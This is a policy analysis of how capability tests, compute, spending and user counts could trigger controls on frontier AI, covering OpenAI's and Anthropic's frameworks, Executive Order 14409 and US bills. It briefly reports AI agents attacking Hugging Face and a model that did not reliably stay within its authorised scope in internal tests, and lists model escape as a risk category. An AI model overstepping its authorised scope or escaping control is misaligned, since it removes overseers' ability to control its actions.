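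Safety benchmarks are less mature than capability tests. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but many cover only narrow topics or use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyber attacks are fairly advanced, while those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many safety tests also measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, and a developer can change those tendencies with further training. If a model refuses every dangerous request in a test, the result is useful evidence about a service whose operator maintains the safeguards, but much weaker evidence about a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

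## What has happened where capability tests already trigger controls?

AI companies tied controls to capability tests before any government did. OpenAI and Anthropic have written policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, and since 2025 both have had to apply them to models whose level they could not establish. The US government followed in June 2026 with plans for a classified test of cyber skills. These measures are the closest precedent for a law that triggers controls at a set test score, though none of them is such a law.

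### How the two companies define their levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is High in biology if it could give meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous one. In cyber, a High model removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical cyber model as one that, when suitably equipped, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

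OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and the April 2025 version required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Under the version in force in 2025, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. These safeguards combine security that should stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights with measures to stop customers from misusing it. A test result can trigger the extra security only after the model exists, when its weights could already be stolen.

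At both companies, staff run many tests, compare the results with what an attacker would need, and set the level by judgement rather than by formula. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Staff can weigh evidence that a formula would ignore, but outsiders cannot reproduce the decision, and the people who make it work for the company that bears the cost of the controls. The EU's Code of Practice similarly leaves the tiers to companies.

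### Levels assigned as a precaution

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without having determined that the model needed it. Its tests had clearly ruled out the weapons risk for earlier models but could not do so for this one. OpenAI made the same choice in July with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates software for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. Its safeguards at launch included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, continuous automated monitoring, and procedures for acting against users who broke the rules.

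OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity at launch, again as a precaution. OpenAI's system card describes automated monitoring and a scheme that gives vetted users access to advanced functions.

Both companies had reversed the burden of proof by applying safeguards unless the tests showed that the model was below the threshold. An inconclusive result therefore triggered the safeguards. A regulator could copy this rule, which provides much of the protection of a safety margin without requiring anyone to estimate the size of the error. The rule is easiest to accept when the controls impose little burden. For example, a filter on biology questions hinders some legitimate researchers, but the company can still sell the model.

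The precaution makes it harder to learn from experience. OpenAI never established whether ChatGPT agent was High, so nobody can tell whether that decision was correct or a false alarm.

Companies also do not always choose the higher level when in doubt. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

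### How the controls on Astra began

The Critical level is a harder test of the precautionary rule because it restricts development as well as release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls.

When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. It had already taken a two-week pause from reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

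OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and, after further evaluations, classified Astra as Critical on 1 September. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access, but limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

| Date | Model | Level | Basis | Controls that began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | Precaution | Stronger security for the weights, filters against help with weapons |
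| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Precaution | Refusal training, continuous monitoring, action against misuse |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Precaution | Automated monitoring, advanced functions for vetted users |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Possibly Critical, cyber | OpenAI could not rule it out | Pause on internal work that did not meet strengthened controls |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical, cyber | OpenAI's finding | Full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers only |

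The restrictions on internal work began 25 days before the designation. If OpenAI had waited for a firm result, its staff could have kept working with Astra under the old controls for most of August. But OpenAI still needed a model to test before it could form even a suspicion, which came nearly four weeks after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and long after the weights had become worth stealing.

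Constantin reports that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework during the same weeks. A company that sets its own thresholds can improve them as soon as it learns something, but it can also move them when a valuable model comes close to crossing them. OpenAI did later label Astra Critical. A legal threshold would still need a rule for revisions during a model's review.

### When the safeguards are not ready

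A threshold restrains a company only if the company will accept delay when its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic had pledged to pause development in that case, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy, in effect since 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on Risk Reports and on published plans called Frontier Safety Roadmaps. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a milder escape clause, which let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

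Such clauses are defensible, because a company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. But they weaken voluntary thresholds most when several companies are closely matched and under pressure to hurry.

OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless both paused or delayed work since then. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models to work on safety and security, and that it cited the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. Anthropic delayed pre-training new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

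OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due for public release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed. This finding is about how the model tends to behave, so a capability threshold alone would not have caught the problem.

In September OpenAI proposed that a safety case should precede frontier reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. By 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before it went to customers. OpenAI also considers it responsible, for now, to train frontier models without live internet access.

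In this system a planned step triggers the review, so a model does not have to score well first. Test results still matter, because reviewers must decide whether the protections are strong enough for the model's capabilities and the access it will have. In principle, this addresses much of the timing problem, but outsiders cannot yet tell how often such a review stops a planned step.

### Executive Order 14409

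President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials. The order does not name a test, a score or an amount of compute.

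The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Developers can ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. If the model does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The early access is meant to help strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

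Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, and that a draft Trump walked away from in May had a 90-day access window.

The 30 days are counted back from the model's release to trusted partners, not to the public. If a company gives those partners a month's head start, the government could see the model up to two months before the public does. But if a company keeps a model for internal use, as OpenAI did with the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack, there is no release date to count back from. A developer can ask for a designation earlier, but the order does not require it to contain the model or secure the weights if the model is designated.

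The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies further gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of models and cyber threats could become a target.

### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

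The government intervened against Anthropic before the framework existed. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. By 9 July, a Congressional Research Service briefing had reported that the administration required the company to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reports that the shutdown lasted nineteen days and that the government imposed it through an export control order, under the laws that restrict transfers of sensitive technology to foreigners. The briefing does not name a legal basis, and it mentions one model where De Mooy refers to Anthropic's models in the plural.

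If De Mooy is right about the legal instrument, the suspension's legal basis was separate from Executive Order 14409, which gives the government no power to stop a release. Officials judged the model dangerous and used a power that Congress had created for a wider purpose. Anthropic had no published criteria to check Fable 5 against beforehand and no defined process for getting it reinstated. Customers discovered without warning that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier.

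OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got milder treatment, with a two-week restricted preview before wider release. De Mooy objects that nobody had defined when the review period started, what could justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. She also reports that roughly 100 organisations had been approved for access without published eligibility criteria. She thinks the process relied on informal pressure and that companies probably calculated that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

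After these two cases, people found the word "voluntary" less reassuring. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed whether the framework was truly voluntary among the open questions. Anthropic had a particular reason for concern, because joining would give an agency of the Defense Department access to its unreleased models. Tom's Hardware notes that the department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company had sued to overturn the label.

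### A finished framework that nobody has published

The Trump administration finished its AI framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but still unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

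This gives those companies an advantage over smaller competitors. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) says that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. They also have more to lose from a late surprise, because nobody can recall published weights.

Several groups have tried to get the document released. The nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to enforce its request for information (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter asking for publication (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system and reported that it was still unclear which models it covered.

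The public has also lost a source of unclassified results, because the Commerce Department's small AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

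Six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House in September. In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Neither deadline depends on a model's test results, so the accord does not replace the missing criteria.

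### Should the threshold be secret?

Keeping a cyber test secret guards against contamination and makes it harder for a company to train its model to fail it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) adds that adversaries could work out from a published benchmark which exploits the government can and cannot detect.

These are reasons to hide the tasks, but much weaker reasons to hide the kinds of ability the test covers, the time limit for a review or the appeal process. An attacker learns little from being told that the NSA looks for models that can break into a well-defended network unaided.

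A developer loses more if it does not know where the threshold is. Take the earlier invented example of a threshold at 160, with forecasts that have a standard error of 3 points. A developer that accepts a 5% chance of a surprise would start to prepare at a forecast of about 155. Now suppose the threshold is secret and the developer's best guess is 160, with a standard error of 6 points. If the two errors are independent, the combined error is

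√(3² + 6²) ≈ 6.7 points

and the developer has to start at about 149. At 15 points of progress a year, that is nearly nine months before its expected crossing instead of four. In practice some companies would prepare too early and others would not prepare at all, because they could not justify the expense of securing a model against a threshold they could only guess at.

The order reduces this problem by letting developers ask about unfinished models and allowing the government to share assessments with them "as appropriate". But a company has to do some training before it can ask. A large company could also narrow down the threshold by submitting a series of models and snapshots, while a newcomer with one model would get only one answer. Companies subject to the test would then learn roughly where the threshold is before the public does.

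De Mooy proposes publishing a simple screen and keeping the detailed tests classified. Developers could use the screen, which might be an amount of compute or a stated capability, to predict before a training run ends whether the government would review the model. She compares this approach with export controls, where officials publish limits such as encryption bit length or computer hardware performance but keep their assessment methods secret. Because a compute limit misses some capable models, she would add tests for dangerous capabilities and checks for material changes after training, and would let officials update the criteria.

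A published screen seems better than full secrecy, provided that the screen only starts a review. A company that stays under a published compute figure gains little if the government can still ask to test its model. If the screen also decided the outcome, companies would know exactly which figure to stay below.

Publishing a screen would not show whether the secret test was sound, and earlier audits found serious faults in a large share of the problems in respected public benchmarks. The NSA's director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says this concentrates authority without outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres have secure facilities, so they could look for errors without making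 the tasks public, and they do not depend on developers for money. Using them would add a step to a review that may last only 30 days.

### Proposals for firmer or more open triggers

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, would make review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers would have to let the NSA examine each covered model, and tell the agency how they had trained it, what safety testing they had done and how they intended to deploy it. They would do this before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

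Under the bill, a developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. De Mooy had asked for such a default. It protects companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing its deadline. Like the executive order, the bill ties the review to deployment, which is late for preventing theft.

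Anthropic's draft legislation would allow a model to be blocked only if it poses an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relies on reporting by Politico. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess the evidence, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order a halt.

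A demanding standard is appropriate for a power to halt a product, but this one requires officials to estimate the number of victims from a model's abilities, which is the step with the least evidence. The standard could hardly justify a control before training, when nobody can show that harm is imminent.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose a shared technical scale with common thresholds that developers may pass only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity and other evaluations.

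Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss that scaling laws predict. If L is the average loss per token, measured with natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6, which means the model's next-token predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely options. Lower is better, and each 0.1 reduction in loss lowers perplexity by about 10%.

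As a trigger for early duties, perplexity has an advantage over every benchmark in Hobbhahn and colleagues' formula, because developers can forecast loss well from smaller models. A company could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the threshold, and a regulator could monitor the loss during training.

The measure is also easy to misread. According to TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Comparison is hard partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. A regulator could measure loss per character on its own text, but it would need access to the model's probabilities. For now, OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

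The improvements that perplexity misses are harder to deal with. The two settings that almost tripled Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 would not have changed its perplexity, and a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to attack computers might predict ordinary text no better than before. A regulator could use a perplexity threshold to identify early that a run is likely to produce a more capable base model, but would have to test separately for what post-training and tools add.

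## How should compute, forecasts and tests be combined?

No early measure, including perplexity, can replace tests of the finished model, so most serious proposals combine several measures. The proposals differ in which measure they use first and what they use each one to decide.

### A separate job for each measure

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives different roles to three kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds identify models that deserve scrutiny and can justify a few precautions, such as stronger security. Capability thresholds are the main trigger for further safeguards, up to a pause in development. Risk thresholds state how likely and how severe a harm society will accept. In theory, risk thresholds are the best basis for a decision, since compute and capability are only proxies for risk.

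Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

Nobody can estimate the risk from an AI model very precisely, so Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

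A hypothetical example shows how hard the last step is. Suppose a government will accept a model that adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major biological attack, and 20 groups attempt one each year. The model can then raise each group's chance of success by at most about 0.005 percentage points (0.1 divided by 20). The laboratory trial with 153 novices could not rule out an increase of six percentage points, more than a thousand times larger.

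Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They still see several advantages in thresholds. For example, a company can measure the risks from hacking and biology in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so it does not accidentally guard against one much more strictly than the other. A company that has fixed its limit in advance also cannot decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable, although it does gain a reason to produce a low estimate.

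Giving each measure a different role makes up for the main weakness it has alone. A rule based only on compute can take effect before training, but it misses efficient models and cannot show which safeguards a model needs. In their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) defend compute as a first filter. They argue that, for a fixed amount of computation per answer, a model with more training compute tends to do better. They also think most companies can tell which side of a threshold they are on, because training runs differ by orders of magnitude. But they would add capability tests, which track risk more closely.

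A rule based only on tests takes effect too late to protect the weights during training. It also needs a second rule about who has to test. Without one, either every developer must test every model, or companies decide for themselves when to test.

### Expensive tests for the most capable models

Vanschoren suggests using cheap tests to decide who must run the expensive ones. Every general-purpose model would take a low-cost set of capability tests, along with quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scored below a set level and showed no warning signs would usually need no further testing. The rest would go on to detailed tests for particular dangers, such as cyber attacks and weapons. Any model meant for a sensitive field, such as medical diagnosis, would also take the detailed tests, whatever its score.

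This saves money, but Vanschoren himself argues that a less capable model may still be dangerous. The exception for sensitive fields addresses this only if the developer declares the intended use, and someone who downloads a small biology model and misuses it makes no such declaration. A regulator could catch some specialised models by adding a few cheap questions about each named danger to the first round.

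The second round needs its own pass mark. On AI Luminate, a benchmark of prompts designed to draw out dangerous or illegal answers, many models fail more than 10% of the time. If one bad answer were enough to trigger the heavier duties, the rule would cover almost every model.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the law to large developers, whatever models they build. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Dean Ball, who also wrote the critique of compute thresholds discussed earlier, co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

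Such a rule applies before a company has designed its next model, so nobody has to forecast what that model will do. It would have covered the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack, because it applies whether or not the developer plans to sell the model. It also covers dangers that no test of a single model would find. For example, a company may guard a valuable algorithm badly, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may also own two models that are dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge.

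Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that capability triggers discourage companies from investigating, because a developer takes on new duties only if it finds a dangerous ability. The public currently depends on the large developers for much of what it knows about these abilities, so discouraging them from looking could do real damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan do allow, in a note, for a cautious trigger based on clearly demonstrated dangerous abilities.

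A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. They find small companies harder to address, because if the cost of developing a dangerous ability keeps falling, a firm that spends far less than $1 billion will eventually be able to build it. They suggest a separate framework while such firms are few and heavy investment in society's defences, but concede that they have no very good answer beyond that.

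Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute thresholds to thresholds based on the developer, partly because they think the special problems come from the models and not from the developers, who vary widely. The disagreement matters less if the two triggers are used for different purposes. A developer-based trigger suits rules on security, internal use and the handling of secrets, because these concern company conduct. But that trigger is a poor way to find a particular dangerous model, since a company's budget is even weaker evidence about the model than the compute used to train it.

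### Counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), another study in the Joint Research Centre's series, defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. Companies above a reporting threshold would supply figures on access through user interfaces and through APIs, which let other software use the model. The regulator would then use these figures to set the level of reach that counts towards systemic risk.

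Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. A slight bias in a model's answers may do little damage with a thousand users and a great deal with a hundred million, even if the model is far from the most advanced. But the number of users, or reach, can be a poor guide to risk. A biological weapon needs only one competent user, a model used only internally has almost no users, and no one can count the people who run downloaded weights. The study presents reach as a complement to compute, capability and safety tests, which answers most of this criticism. Reach works as a late trigger for harms that grow with use, but it can't be used before release.

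The table compares the designs, including one in which controls begin provisionally and a good test result can lift them.

| Design | When it can begin | What it mainly misses | Who bears the burden | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | Before training | Efficient, distilled and specialised models | Developers of large models, including harmless ones | Regulators with hardware or cloud records |
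| Tests alone | Once there is a model to test | Harm before the results, abilities the tests fail to draw out | Every developer, if all must test | Evaluators with access to the model |
| Compute filter, then tests | Scrutiny before training, safeguards after tests | Models below the filter, harm while tests are pending | Large developers, mainly for testing | Regulators for compute, evaluators for tests |
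| Provisional controls that a test can lift | Before training | Models below the filter, dangerous models that pass | Large developers, until they have results | The same, plus security inspectors |
| Company spending or revenue | Before a model is planned | Small companies with dangerous models | Large companies, whatever they build | Auditors of company accounts |
| Number of users | After release | Internal, stolen and rarely used models | Popular services | The provider, but nobody for downloaded weights |

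### An example with 100 models

Suppose developers train 100 models, ten of which are dangerous. A compute filter flags nine of the ten, along with 20 of the 90 harmless ones. Tests on these 29 models catch eight of the nine dangerous ones and wrongly flag two of the 20 harmless ones. A regulator could put strict duties on all 29, or only on the ten that fail the tests. It could also drop the filter and run the tests, with the same error rates, on all 100 models.

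| Rule | Models tested | Models under strict duties | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict duties for all 29 | 0 | 29 | 1 | 20 |
| Strict duties for the ten that fail | 29 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Test all 100, strict duties for those that fail | 100 | About 18 | About 1 | 9 |

Testing the models that the filter flags clears 18 harmless models but misses one more dangerous one. Testing all 100 instead catches roughly one more dangerous model, but takes 71 more tests and produces seven more false alarms. About half the models that fail are then harmless, compared with a fifth when the filter comes first. The test's error rate is the same, but it is applied to 90 harmless models instead of 20.

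The third row may also be too favourable. Some models escape a compute filter because they are small and specialised, and a general test may miss them for the same reason. If so, testing everyone would find less than one extra dangerous model.

### Controls while the tests are pending

These counts leave out time. Suppose the test results arrive six months after training begins, and the regulator follows each model for 18 months. If strict duties start only after a failed test, all ten dangerous models go without them for the first six months.

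With provisional controls, all 29 flagged models start under the strict duties, and the 19 that pass the tests are released from them after six months. One dangerous model is uncontrolled for the first six months and two for the remaining twelve, a total of 30 model-months. Twenty harmless models are controlled unnecessarily for the first six months, and the two of them that fail the tests for another twelve, a total of 144 model-months.

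In the table comparing the rules, each month of controls on a harmless model counts as one unit of loss, and each month without controls on a dangerous model counts as R units. The table excludes the cost of testing.

| Rule | Dangerous months without controls | Harmless months under controls | Cost if R = 1 | Cost if R = 5 | Cost if R = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict duties for all 29 from the start | 18 | 360 | 378 | 450 | 810 |
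| Duties only after a failed test | 84 | 24 | 108 | 444 | 2,124 |
| Provisional controls on the 29, then tests | 30 | 144 | 174 | 294 | 894 |
| Test all 100, duties after a failed test | 73 | 108 | 181 | 475 | 1,941 |

Waiting for the tests is cheapest if R is below about 2.2, and provisional controls are cheapest from there up to 18. If R is between 18 and 70, the regulator should keep strict duties on all 29 models even if they pass the tests. Above 70, the filter is too risky, and putting strict duties on all 100 models is cheapest. Testing all 100 is never the cheapest of these options.

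R is a ratio, so it depends on the cost of the control as well as on the harm. Guarding a model's weights for a few months may cost little compared with the damage a thief could do, which makes R large and favours an early, broad rule. R is smaller for keeping a useful product off the market, because that is expensive, so there is a stronger case for waiting for results. A regulator could therefore sensibly use different rules for different controls on the same model.

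Forecasts help most in the six months before the results. Suppose they clear half of the 20 harmless models before training but also wrongly clear one of the nine dangerous ones. Clearing these models early avoids 60 months of unnecessary controls but adds six months of exposure, so it is worthwhile if R is below ten. If the forecasts wrongly clear three dangerous models, it is worthwhile only if R is below about 3.3. Clearing only models whose forecasts are well below the threshold reduces these mistakes. Every cleared model should still take the final tests.

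### Who has to prove what?

Provisional controls largely remove the incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a company that needs a good result before it can drop an expensive control has a reason to test early. The company could still get that result by using a weak harness, so it has no reason to test thoroughly. It can run the preliminary tests, but an independent evaluator should run the test that determines whether the controls are lifted.

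The developer has better information than the regulator, which is another reason to put the burden of proof on it. The EU does this when a provider contests its classification, and OpenAI and Anthropic took on the same burden when they applied safeguards to models they could not clear through testing. But nobody can prove that a model completely lacks an ability, so provisional controls become permanent if every inconclusive result keeps them in place.

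A law can limit that danger by stating what counts as enough evidence, for example a fixed set of tests run by an approved evaluator with a stated amount of time and money. Arnold and Bernardo describe other choices in designing exemptions. The company or a third party might certify the model, or the regulator might have to approve. The exemption could be permanent or temporary, and could follow from a formula or from judgement. For a model on a company's own servers, the best fit seems to be a temporary exemption that ends with the next major change to the harness or training, because the model's abilities can grow after the test.

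The more severe the control, the more the burden of proof should fall on the government. It is reasonable to require a company to show that its weights no longer need special protection, but the government should have to provide evidence to order a product withdrawn. The default when a regulator misses its deadline can also depend on the type of control. Letting the developer go ahead, as the American AI Security Act would, is reasonable for a release, but security protections should stay in place until the regulator decides.

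### The triggers in current federal proposals

The main proposals in Congress use the company and its compute to decide whom to regulate. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the binding duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained the most powerful models. These companies would have to publish a safety framework and have licensed auditors check their compliance every six months. The frontier rules would expire after three years, as would the draft's ban on state laws about how companies build models. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft includes a revenue threshold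 in its basic definition of a frontier developer.

In July the two sponsors introduced a bill based on one part of the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26 compute threshold used in the state laws and replaces the draft's revenue figure with two tiers. A "large" developer must have had both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the corresponding figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

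The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a framework explaining how they judge whether a model has a capability that could cause a catastrophe, and how they use the results to decide on release and internal use. A licensed verification organisation would also assess very large developers. To get a licence, an organisation would have to tell the Commerce Department which benchmarks and methods it will use and how it will keep them current, and it could lose the licence if technology makes those methods obsolete. The bill therefore uses benchmarks to assess developers but not to determine which developers it covers. This avoids writing a test into law that may last only a year or two, but two licensed organisations could still judge similar models differently.

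A company counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a frontier model, but it has 90 days after it first qualifies as a large one to publish its framework, and longer if the Act is less than nine months old. Large training runs usually take two to four months, so a new developer could finish most of its first run before it had to publish a framework.

The FRONTIER Act calls a risk catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or causes property losses above $1 billion. The Act uses this definition to specify which risks companies should assess. Anthropic's draft bill, which has nearly the same thresholds, lets the government block a model if a risk of that size is imminent.

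Two other proposals respond to AI that speeds up AI research. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post by Fist, Khan and colleagues, mostly from the Institute for Progress, suggests how the government could slow, or "pace", development if it ever has to. The government would first specify the thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI more widely. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so their recommendations concentrate on preparation.

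Fist and colleagues also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026. It would require reports on internal models, including any that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This trigger has the weakness Ball and Ramakrishnan identified, because it depends on what a company notices about its own model. But a duty to report is light enough that most companies would gain little by choosing not to notice.

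None of these proposals was law in December 2026. The FRONTIER Act is numbered H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026), but no committee action on it appears to have been reported. Anthropic's draft is a company's proposal, and the institute's thresholds are a recommendation. A new Congress with a Democratic majority in the House takes office in January (Common Dreams, *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'*, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

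### Revising the thresholds

Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because every fixed threshold will eventually cover the wrong models. They say lawmakers leave it out because companies dislike surprises, because some agencies lack the expertise, and because lawmakers fear that an agency will extend the law far beyond its purpose. They propose regular reviews, a named body with enough staff and data, and a purpose clause that limits what an update can do. For example, a clause might allow the agency to add only models that are the most advanced in some field or that substantially increase a named risk.

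The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions. The Commerce Department would review the thresholds at least every two years, explain its decision publicly, and give 180 days' notice of a change. But the department could only raise the thresholds, and lowering them would take an act of Congress. The bill requires the department to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which allow a dangerous ability to appear at lower compute, but the department could only record the problem. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 by a first review two years from now.

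The one-way rule protects small companies from an agency that wants to regulate everyone. A purpose clause would give them much of the same protection and still let the agency extend regulation to smaller models that pose a known danger.

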